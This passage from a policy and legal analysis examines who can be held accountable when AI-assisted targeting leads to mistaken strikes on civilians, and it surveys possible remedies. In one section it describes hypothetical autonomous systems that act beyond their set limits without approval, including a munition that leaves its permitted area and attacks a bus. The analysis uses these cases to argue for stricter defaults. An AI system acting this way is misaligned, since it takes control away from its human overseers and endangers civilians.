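Showing that an attack broke the law can be harder. If the attackers did everything feasible and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say that they broke no rule and that the state owes nothing. The attack on the bus carrying irrigation pipes may well be such a case, since the munition had passed careful tests, but the school example isn't, because the analyst skipped an easy check.

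Under Article 91 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (ICRC), a state that breaks the rules as a party to a conflict must pay compensation "if the case demands". It is also responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The article doesn't specify where victims' families can collect the money.

Victims of an attack can't go to the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Their own government may not want to bring a case, or may have no treaty that allows one. If they sue in their own country's courts, the attacking state can usually claim immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012, even for war crimes that German forces had committed in Italy. The attacking state's courts may also be closed to them. The United States lets people sue the government for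 negligence, but Congress excluded claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. Military secrecy also makes it harder to prove what went wrong.

The families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 met several of these obstacles. Some sued the US government in California, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1992 because the *Vincennes* had been engaged in combat. Iran had brought its own case to the International Court of Justice, relying on civil aviation treaties. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the shootdown, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The families received money because their government was willing to sue and had a treaty that might allow it, and a family in Somalia or Gaza can't count on either.

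### Attacking civilians by mistake

Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court (ICC) can generally act if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a national of one. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court couldn't try anyone over the strike in Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, but Israel disputes that it has jurisdiction.

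Three crimes in Article 8 could be relevant to a mistaken strike in a war between states:

- intentionally directing attacks against civilians;
- intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, such as an ordinary school;
- intentionally launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive to the expected military advantage.

Article 30 sets out what a prosecutor must prove about the accused's state of mind. People intend an act if they mean to do it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know about a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

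The commander in the example meant to attack the building but didn't know it was a school. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses someone if it negates the state of mind the crime requires. The commander is therefore not guilty of intentionally attacking a civilian object, and neither are the analyst, the lawyer and the crew. The third crime doesn't apply either, because the file predicted no civilian deaths.

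A mistaken belief about the target doesn't have to be reasonable to rule out a war crime. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), gives the examples of a soldier who attacks an ambulance believing it is a tank, and a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters. Neither would be guilty, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Gaeta pointed out that the crime of attacking civilians doesn't require anybody to die. An officer who knowingly fires at a school and misses can therefore be guilty.

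For example, in October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The strike didn't involve AI; the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban held. The US military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but the military said this wasn't a war crime because nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, prosecuted none, and offered families about $6,000 for each death.

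AI-supported targeting raises a less familiar problem, because a commander may know the error rate of a whole list of targets. If 2 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong, the commander can expect about 20 mistaken attacks and be practically certain of at least one. A prosecutor might argue that the commander was aware that attacks on civilians would occur in the ordinary course of events. But the commander had good reason to think that any single target was military, and the crimes in Article 8 concern attacks directed at particular people or objects. A court would probably look at each attack separately, and for each one the commander knew only of a 2 percent risk that the target was wrong.

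### Recklessness and "wilful" attacks

A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it without justification, and negligent if they didn't know about the risk but should have. This difference could matter for Minab, where the UN mission accused the United States of knowingly taking a substantial risk, not of aiming at a school.

Recklessness probably isn't enough for the ICC to convict someone of attacking civilians. According to Gaeta, the court requires direct intent, so the accused must have meant to commit the violation or known with certainty that it would happen.

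Additional Protocol I requires a lower level of intent than the ICC does. Article 85 makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if this causes death or serious injury. Gaeta told the ICRC meeting that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilfully" to include accepting a risk, and that the ICRC's commentary on the treaty agrees. States that have joined the protocol must make grave breaches crimes in their own law, so a national court may be able to convict someone whom the ICC would have to acquit.

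Gaeta also thought that accepting a risk was generally enough under customary law. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, challenges the claim that tribunal rulings establish such a general rule, and questions how much authority those rulings have as a source of customary law. Some courts might therefore not convict a reckless commander.

The table applies both treaties to the commander in the school example. It uses Gaeta's interpretation and assumes that the court has jurisdiction.

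| What the commander knew | Rome Statute | "Wilfully" in Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school full of children | Guilty | Guilty |
| A recent report said it was probably a school, but there was no time pressure and the commander approved the strike anyway | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| The database contained some old errors, but nothing suggested one here | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
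| Nothing, although a careful officer would have checked | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The hardest cases fall between a specific warning and a general awareness that errors happen. In 2004, ruling on the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that to be liable, someone who orders an attack must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow. They rejected a standard under which any risk would be enough, because every military order carries some possibility of a crime. Knowing about a one-in-50 error rate probably doesn't meet the judges' standard, but knowing about an alert on the school's own record might, depending on how often such alerts are right.

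### Command responsibility

Military lawyers often answer worries about autonomous weapons by pointing to command responsibility, the rule that commanders can be criminally liable for what their forces do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one;
2. forces under the accused's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
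3. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control those forces properly;
4. the accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to commit it;
5. the accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The second element requires somebody else to have committed a crime, so a commander's carelessness is not enough, even though the words "should have known" suggest it is. If the analyst honestly thought the school was a barracks, the analyst committed no war crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent.

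Replacing the analyst with an autonomous weapon doesn't make prosecution easier. A weapon can't form the intent that a war crime requires, and a commander can't refer it for prosecution. Heller reports that nearly all scholars on both sides of the debate deny that a machine can be a subordinate in this sense, although Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias disagree.

If an analyst deliberately approves schools as targets out of revenge, a commander who negligently fails to notice can go to prison under Article 28. Strangely, the article doesn't apply if the same commander negligently approves a school and no subordinate has committed a crime, even though the commander may have been equally careless and just as many children may have died.

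Other versions of the rule are more favourable to superiors. Additional Protocol I, as set out in the ICRC's *Article 86*, covers superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing a breach. The Blaškić judges likewise refused to treat "had reason to know" in their tribunal's statute as a negligence standard. Malik and colleagues take this to mean that knowing what a system could do isn't enough for liability. A system acting at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm occurs. For civilian superiors, such as a software company's managers, the Rome Statute requires knowledge or conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated the crimes.

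Command responsibility could still be useful when a person deliberately misuses an AI system. Heller notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal, in its case against the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, required prosecutors to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control, but not to name them. If someone in a targeting cell secretly changed the software to select civilians, a commander might therefore be liable even if investigators couldn't work out who did it.

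### The companies that built the software

The ICC can't try a company because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits its jurisdiction to human beings. An executive or engineer could face charges for helping to commit a crime, but the court would need proof that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and selling software that makes mistakes doesn't meet that test.

The families could instead sue the company for compensation. Under ordinary product liability law, they would have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. A defect can be an error in making a particular item, a flaw in the design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. The families might argue that the ranking software was defectively designed because it didn't show the age of its data, or that the company should have warned the military that it had tested the software only against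 the same outdated database.

The company would reply that the government owned the database and that an analyst approved the target. Neither fact necessarily defeats the claim, because a manufacturer may have to allow for predictable misuse. US law gives military suppliers two stronger defences.

The US Supreme Court set out the government-contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards against the water pressure. The court decided that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier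 but not to the government.

These conditions suit a hatch better than software that learns from data. If a contract required the software to rank targets with 95 percent accuracy but didn't specify how, the families could argue that the government never approved the feature that caused the error. The developer might answer that the military tested the software, saw how it behaved and chose to keep using it. The warning condition could be the families' best argument. If the developer knew that its test scores didn't reflect errors in the database, and the military didn't know, the developer had to warn the military.

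The other defence comes from the rule that protects the government from claims about combat. Relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 also sued companies that had helped build the Aegis system, alleging that defects in it contributed to the shootdown. The appeals court rejected these claims as well, reasoning that the military owes no duty of care in combat to the people it directs force against, even if it misidentifies them, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly. In 2009 a different appeals court extended similar protection to contractors whose staff work within military operations under military command. A company that keeps engineers at a headquarters to run targeting software would probably try to rely on that ruling.

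These are American rules, and a foreign court might rule differently. The European Union's new product liability law, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It is uncertain whether victims of a strike outside Europe could use it against a military supplier.

One reason to protect suppliers from liability is that a company would charge the government more, or stop selling to it, if it had to compensate everyone whom an army mistakenly attacked with its products. Another is that the government decides how to use the equipment. But these reasons are most convincing if the government itself compensates the victims. When both the government and its supplier are immune, the victims' families get nothing from either. The military could still sue the company for breach of contract, but any money would go to the military.

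### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Heller doesn't deny that an autonomous weapon can kill civilians without leaving anyone to convict. He argues that this is a reason to ban such weapons only if the accountability gap is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

Heller considers the existing responsibility gap large. Wind can blow bombs aimed at a military base into a neighbourhood. Dozens of civilians can arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is in the air. A soldier can kill a child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. Nobody goes to prison for these deaths if the people who caused them didn't intend them, know they would happen or recklessly risk them.

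Heller also thinks having many people involved can make a prosecution easier. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it may have known. Heller says a court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

Heller's example is open to question because a person who aids a crime normally has to help someone who commits one, and the officer in the example is innocent. The Rome Statute covers committing a crime through an innocent person, but the programmer would still need the required intent and knowledge. A programmer who knew only that such errors were possible would probably not be convicted at the ICC.

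Heller argues more convincingly that a commander who learns that a weapon has acted unpredictably and killed civilians can hardly plead ignorance after using it again in the same way. A machine's records may also be more informative than a soldier's memory. He concludes that critics would have to show that autonomous weapons make unpunishable errors more often than human soldiers do, and he expects the weapons to improve faster than people.

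Bo argued in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that comparing humans with autonomous weapons is misleading. Armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so an error may not be attributable to either alone. Programmers choose the categories, other workers label the data, and the software then shapes what an officer thinks is worth attacking. There are also too few statistics on human targeting errors to compare them with a machine's, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield.

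She mainly objects that an existing failure to hold people accountable isn't a good reason to accept the same failure in future. The word "mistake" can hide problems that an armed force could have fixed. She quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can persuade themselves that someone else's information was at fault. AI adds more steps at which people can do this.

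Bo expects criminal law to need changes in three areas. Courts must decide who "launches" an attack when a machine selects the target. Prosecutors may have to rely more on failures to supervise and on risks that people should have foreseen, because people increasingly oversee these systems. Prosecutors must also connect a programmer's decision to a death years later and far away, which may be impossible if nobody can explain the software's output. She knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

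Heller and Bo disagree less than their titles suggest. Heller's comparison with human soldiers is a fair test of whether the accountability gap justifies a ban. But Bo asks whether the law should leave the gap open, and Heller's point that the gap is old doesn't answer that question. If anything, his examples strengthen the case for changing the law for every weapon.

Applying Heller's test also requires deciding whether his phrase "more often" refers to errors per attack or total errors. The total can rise even with a more accurate weapon if an army launches more attacks.

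Bo's changes would have drawbacks too. A crime of failing to supervise could easily turn the analyst into a moral crumple zone and spare the commander who set the three-minute limit, a kind of misplaced blame she warns against. The ICC's judges also can't adopt a lower standard on their own, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. States would have to amend the treaty or change their own laws.

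### War torts

Criminal law may be the wrong way to compensate people after a mistake. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation, and in some areas, such as accidents with explosives, the defendant must pay even if nobody was careless. In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a similar rule for war. States would pay for serious violations of the law of armed conflict involving their autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict, whatever the weapon and whether or not the attack was lawful.

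Under the broader version, the families in the school example would have to show that the state's missile killed their children. They wouldn't need to see the database's history or the analyst's screen, or prove that the military used AI. The families of the bus passengers could also claim, even if everyone had behaved reasonably. The broader version suits the way errors happen. Crootof, in a passage Bo quotes, explains that errors in equipment, data, communication and use compound one another, so looking for a single cause can be pointless.

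War torts could also give states a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a team of reviewers costs $1 million a year and prevents ten civilian deaths. The team saves the state $60,000 in compensation if the state pays $6,000 per death, but $2 million, twice the team's cost, if the state must pay $200,000 per death.

One objection is that the same arithmetic might lead a rich state to regard civilian deaths as an affordable expense. If payments depended on victims' lost earnings, killing poor people would also cost less. Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so paying wouldn't excuse a deliberate attack. But if an attack was merely careless, it's possible that nobody would be punished under either system.

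Another difficulty is that a state defending itself would have to pay for accidental deaths among the aggressor's civilians. An enemy might place more of its forces near homes and schools, knowing that each attack would damage the defender's reputation and now also cost it money. A tribunal could reduce the payment when the enemy had deliberately endangered civilians, but it would then have to investigate fault again, which would slow the claims.

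States could also respond by hiding strikes or disputing that the dead were civilians. Somebody would have to check claims in places where fighting continues and records are poor. The states that carry out the most strikes have the least reason to accept the scheme, since they would pay most of the compensation. Crootof's proposal seems to address the families' financial losses better than any existing route, but it depends on governments agreeing to give up protections they now have.

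The table sets out what each route could achieve after a mistaken strike.

| Route | Who it can reach | What someone must prove | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The attacking state | A breach of international law by its armed forces | Reasonable mistakes may break no rule; victims rarely have a court that will hear them |
| Rome Statute, attacking civilians | Anyone who took part, if the ICC has jurisdiction | Intent and knowledge | Honest mistakes, even grossly careless ones, and probably recklessness |
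| Protocol I, "wilful" attacks | The same people, in national courts | Intent or acceptance of a serious risk, and death or serious injury | Negligence; states that haven't joined or don't prosecute |
| Command responsibility | Military commanders and civilian superiors | A subordinate's crime, and a failure to prevent or punish it | No crime by a subordinate means no liability |
| Military discipline | Members of the armed forces | A breach of orders or duty | The armed force investigates itself; victims receive nothing |
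| Product liability | Software and weapons companies | A defect that caused the harm | In the United States, the contractor defence and protection for combat activities |
| War torts (proposed) | The attacking state | That its attack harmed civilians | No state has agreed to it; no individual is punished |

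## Ways to keep people answerable

Prosecution and compensation, including the proposed war torts, begin after a strike has gone wrong. Other measures are meant to ensure beforehand that somebody understands the system, checks its output and can explain the decision. The best known is meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon's use to answer for its effects.

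Article 36, the British campaign group that Richard Moyes helped to found, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It spread among diplomats, partly because it left open what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no agreed definition, although most versions share four elements: operators with training and clear information, a way for them to intervene in time, a predictable and well-tested system, and a framework of accountability that covers the system from design to retirement.

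### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Someone who breaks a window during a seizure doesn't control the movement in this sense, because no reason could have stopped it. For people working with machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

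- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in the place where it operates.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" can include the people and procedures around a machine. Neither condition requires anyone to press a button at the moment of attack, and having a person approve every target on a screen might not satisfy either one. A ship's defensive gun might meet both if it reliably fires only at missiles and the captain knows when it is likely to go wrong.

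A command can test for tracking by changing one morally relevant fact and seeing whether the proposal changes. In the school example, the barracks became a school but the database entry stayed the same, so the software did not change the building's ranking. The analyst, who looked only at the label and the ranking, would have approved it either way. An analyst who had to open a recent photograph would see visible changes such as a playground, though perhaps not a clinic inside an office block. Before a war, a command could give its staff a few dozen sites that it knows have changed use and count how many they reject.

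Tracing fails in the example because different people hold different parts of the necessary knowledge. The developer knows the program was tested only against the database, but not that reviewers will get three minutes per target. The commander knows about the three minutes and expects to answer for the strike, but doesn't know how the developer tested the program. Minab may be a real case. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence knew what their jobs were but misunderstood the tool.

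A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Mysyshyn told the September 2026 congressional hearing that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI won't correct the assumption. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment think tank made a similar point about commanders who decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, Military Times reported. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, people set the limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths that the strikes followed. Control makes it fair to blame them for that limit, but it doesn't make the strikes any more acceptable.

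Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived their conditions from a theory of responsibility, not from experiments. The conditions help diagnose what is wrong with an approval screen, but no trial has shown that commands that meet them hit fewer schools.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong goal for armed forces. They define control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. An enemy can jam the link this oversight needs, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on mission command, which many Western armies already use with people. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out.

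In their invented example, aircraft can't reach a badly wounded soldier, so the commander uses a driverless vehicle. Its software offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through at first, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives partway through.

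Late approval does little harm in a rescue, but if a loitering munition lost contact, searched beyond its permitted area and attacked a bus, the commander's objection would come too late. A weapon needs a stricter default, such as not attacking when it reaches a limit and nobody answers. This would give up some of the resilience to jamming that Hepworth and colleagues want, at least for attacks outside the agreed limits.

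They also argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment, so any responsibility gap is only apparent. They add that a military unit's existing rules and norms can provide accountability. But as with the ship's captain who lost her command, having to answer for a system isn't the same as deserving blame. Holding a whole unit accountable could even worsen the problem of many hands, unless orders name individuals.

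Tracking and tracing don't require constant supervision either. A commander who sets clear limits and knows how the machine behaves within them could satisfy both conditions, so the objection applies mainly to rules that require a live operator. Command also does little to help the analyst at the screen, because an order to avoid schools doesn't help if the database lists a school as a barracks.

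### Handlers who train with the system

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to military dogs. A dog's handler can't see into its mind but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and answers for the decision to let it off the leash. Wood wants the people who use military AI to have a similar job. They would help train the system, try to trick it, go with it on operations and help investigate its mistakes. They could halt a strike and would have some say over how engineers retrained the system afterwards.

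This gives the responsible person more knowledge and power than the analyst in the school example has. It would also help with tracing, since someone who has spent months trying to break a program should know its weaknesses. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of AI but, as Wood observes, doesn't specify how they should get it.

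Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. One faulty program can spread the same mistake across many weapons, and an enemy can corrupt its data. Handlers can also become too attached to their robots. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot, which is meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

A handler's "gut feelings", which Wood hopes will provide a quick check in combat, are harder to rely on. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition only in fairly regular environments where they find out whether they were right. Unlike a dog handler, who sees the dog bite the wrong person, an analyst may never learn that a target was a school. Joseph Chapa told the September hearing that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs, which would make experience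 a poorer guide. A software update could also undo months of familiarity. Even when a system is consistent, people who are used to it may watch it less carefully, as the simulated-flight experiments found.

Wood calls the proposal a sketch. A force could test it by giving trained handlers and ordinary analysts the same targets, including some known to be wrong, and comparing how many of the wrong ones each group catches.

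### Rules for weapons and rules for software

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

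The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists its four "pillars" as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline fell in early September. Military Times was still citing the 2023 version of the directive that month, and it is unclear whether a new one exists.

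The US military has revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how its forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, which senior officers approved in April, and NDTV carries the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as keeping a human in the loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the story, says the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control.

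Lawyers also review new weapons before forces use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States does such reviews under its own policy. Whether "means or method" includes targeting software is disputed. Even if it does, a lawyer reviewing the software before use can't know that one of its records will be ten years out of date. An update may also change how the software behaves after the review.

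Legal reviews of weapons are under pressure to move faster. Under a Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be enough for a familiar system in a narrow defensive role, but it leaves little time to test a program that behaves differently in each new place.

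The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others. *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, in The News International, quotes Cordula Droege, a Red Cross official: "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems." The proposed restrictions, which include limits on the area and duration of an attack, would help a commander know what a weapon might encounter. These restrictions would have covered the munition that hit the bus, but not the software that ranked the school.

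States discussed these proposals in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at the review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the convention requires every member to agree. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) describes the result as "kicking the can down the road". The expert group's new two-year mandate lets it recommend whether the instrument should be binding. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

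States could instead negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Supporters of a ban on landmines left the conventional-weapons talks in the 1990s and agreed a treaty among themselves. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence states outside it but wouldn't bind the countries building most of the weapons.

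| Rule | Status in November 2026 | What it requires | Does it cover decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy; update ordered | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior review of most new autonomous weapons | Only as part of a weapon; probably not a separate program such as Maven |
| US targeting doctrine | Revised in April, not public | Care not to rely too much on AI output | Yes, but it is guidance |
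| Legal review of new weapons | Treaty duty for members of Protocol I; US policy | A check before use on whether the weapon would be unlawful | Disputed |
| Red Cross treaty proposals | Not law | Bans on some autonomous weapons, limits on others | No |
| UN expert group's draft | Two more years of talks | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Mostly not, because a person chooses the target |
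| Duty to verify targets | Existing law of armed conflict | Everything feasible to check that a target is lawful | Yes, whatever tool people use |

The rules written for autonomous weapons mostly leave out the kind of software Centcom was using before Minab. The duty to verify targets covers it but doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs or who must check how old a record is.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

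In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and didn't think a supplier should decide how the military operates. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic then challenged the designation in court.

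The war with Iran began the next day, and Mother Jones lists Claude among the tools the Pentagon has used in it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the strike on the school in Minab crossed either of Anthropic's lines. People approved the target and launched the missiles. The strike could have happened the same way even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms.

Requiring human approval gives somebody the power to stop a strike and gives investigators somebody to question, but it is not enough on its own. The requirement also may not last. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the revised doctrine says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

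A stronger contract would specify what the person approving a target must do. It could require the screen to show when someone last checked the evidence, require a second source for every target, and let the supplier inspect the records after a mistake. A company would struggle to enforce these terms on classified networks, and might lose the work to a less demanding rival if it insisted on them. The terms would be more effective as government rules for every supplier.

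### Matching remedies to failures

The table lists practical measures and the failure each one addresses. Most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work or from reasoning about known failures, because armed forces have published few tests of their own reviewers.

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each person assumes that someone else has checked | Name who must verify each input | Fits the reports about Minab; untested |
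| Reviewers have too little time | Limit approvals per reviewer | Good laboratory evidence that monitoring suffers under load; some medical laboratories have legal limits |
| Several reviewers rely on one faulty record | Independent civilian-harm review with other sources | Follows from how shared errors work; little field data |
| Nobody can explain why a target was chosen | Keep records of the data, software and human decisions | Flight recorders have helped to explain many air crashes |
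| A mistake recurs, or one operator takes all the blame | Publish investigations | Encouraging history in aviation, where many other things also improved |
| People have little reason to check carefully | Hold them accountable for accuracy, not volume | Helped students; no significant effect on pilots |

### Naming who checks, and how much

A few lines in a contract might have prevented the confusion over whether Maven checked for old intelligence. They would specify who checks the age of each record, the maximum age allowed and what happens to a target that fails the check. The command would also need to name an officer for each data source who has the authority to withdraw its records from use.

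The Pentagon already writes rules like this for other purposes. Its counter-drone memorandum requires every approval barrier to have a designated owner and a timeline. Its new instruction on software development, in effect since 8 September, makes development teams fully accountable for AI-generated code and treats that code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction doesn't cover targeting, but it would be odd to require less checking for a proposed strike than for AI-generated code.

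Naming a verifier who has no time to check targets only makes that person easier to blame. A limit on approvals has to be based on how long a proper check takes. If each check takes 12 minutes and a verifier can do six hours of careful work a day, that verifier can check 30 targets a day. A command that wants to attack 1,000 new targets in a day needs 34 verifiers. If it has ten, it can check 300 targets and has to postpone the rest or admit that nobody has checked them.

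American law limits the workload of laboratory staff who check cervical smears for cancer. After reports in the 1980s that overworked staff were missing cancers, Congress tightened the rules, and one person may now examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The laboratory must also set a limit for each person based on their performance, and a second person must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases judged normal. A targeting cell could have a separate team re-examine 10 percent of its approved targets before any attack.

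A command could also test its reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. If a cell added 50 wrong targets to its queue and reviewers caught 30, it could estimate that they catch about 60 percent of such errors, with a plausible range of roughly 46 to 74 percent. Someone would have to ensure that no false target could reach a launch crew. Mysyshyn recommended testing under realistic time pressure and testing whether operators can interrupt the system.

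### An independent review of civilian harm

A civilian-harm team is most useful when it checks sources that the targeting staff didn't, such as business listings, recent satellite images or people who know the area. It should be able to delay a strike, or at least send a disagreement to a more senior officer. Reviews of certain targets, such as those with old records and homes nearby, also have to be compulsory, which they weren't before Minab.

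Requiring the team by law doesn't guarantee that it will work. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Yet the inspector general's May 2026 review found that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, in addition to the lost staff and the lapsed steering committee, Military Times reported. Without such data, the Pentagon would struggle to tell whether AI-assisted strikes kill more or fewer civilians than other strikes. A law that protected the team would have to set minimum staffing and funding, and require someone outside the chain of command to report on both.

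### Records and published investigations

The US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. A useful record would include the software version, the data it used and the date of each entry, the score it gave the target, and any warnings. It would also show what the reviewer opened, who overrode a warning and who set the time limit for the review. Without the time limit, the record would be misleading, because it would show that an analyst spent only three minutes on a school but not that the analyst's orders allowed no more.

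The software instruction already requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. Targeting records would be more sensitive, but the Pentagon could keep them secret and still let investigators read them. Even then, investigators couldn't learn everything from the records, because a log of a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't show how the network got from one to the other. Chapa urged policymakers to consider whether investigators can audit a system's decisions, and the best time to do that is before buying the system.

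Congress could require much of this information with a small change to the law. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress each year, but it doesn't have to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to go further and review whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified their targets across thousands of strikes. Reviewing every strike, or a random sample, would also catch mistakes that no journalist noticed.

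More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the Minab school as a target, and the Pentagon has still not published its findings. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that the public often learns about military AI from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments. Civil aviation has a better model. Air-crash investigators usually publish their findings, and international rules separate their work from decisions about blame, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. A military version would need a separate criminal investigation for suspected crimes. It would also have to leave out some secrets, but it could usually disclose that a record was last checked 11 years ago.

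### The case for speed

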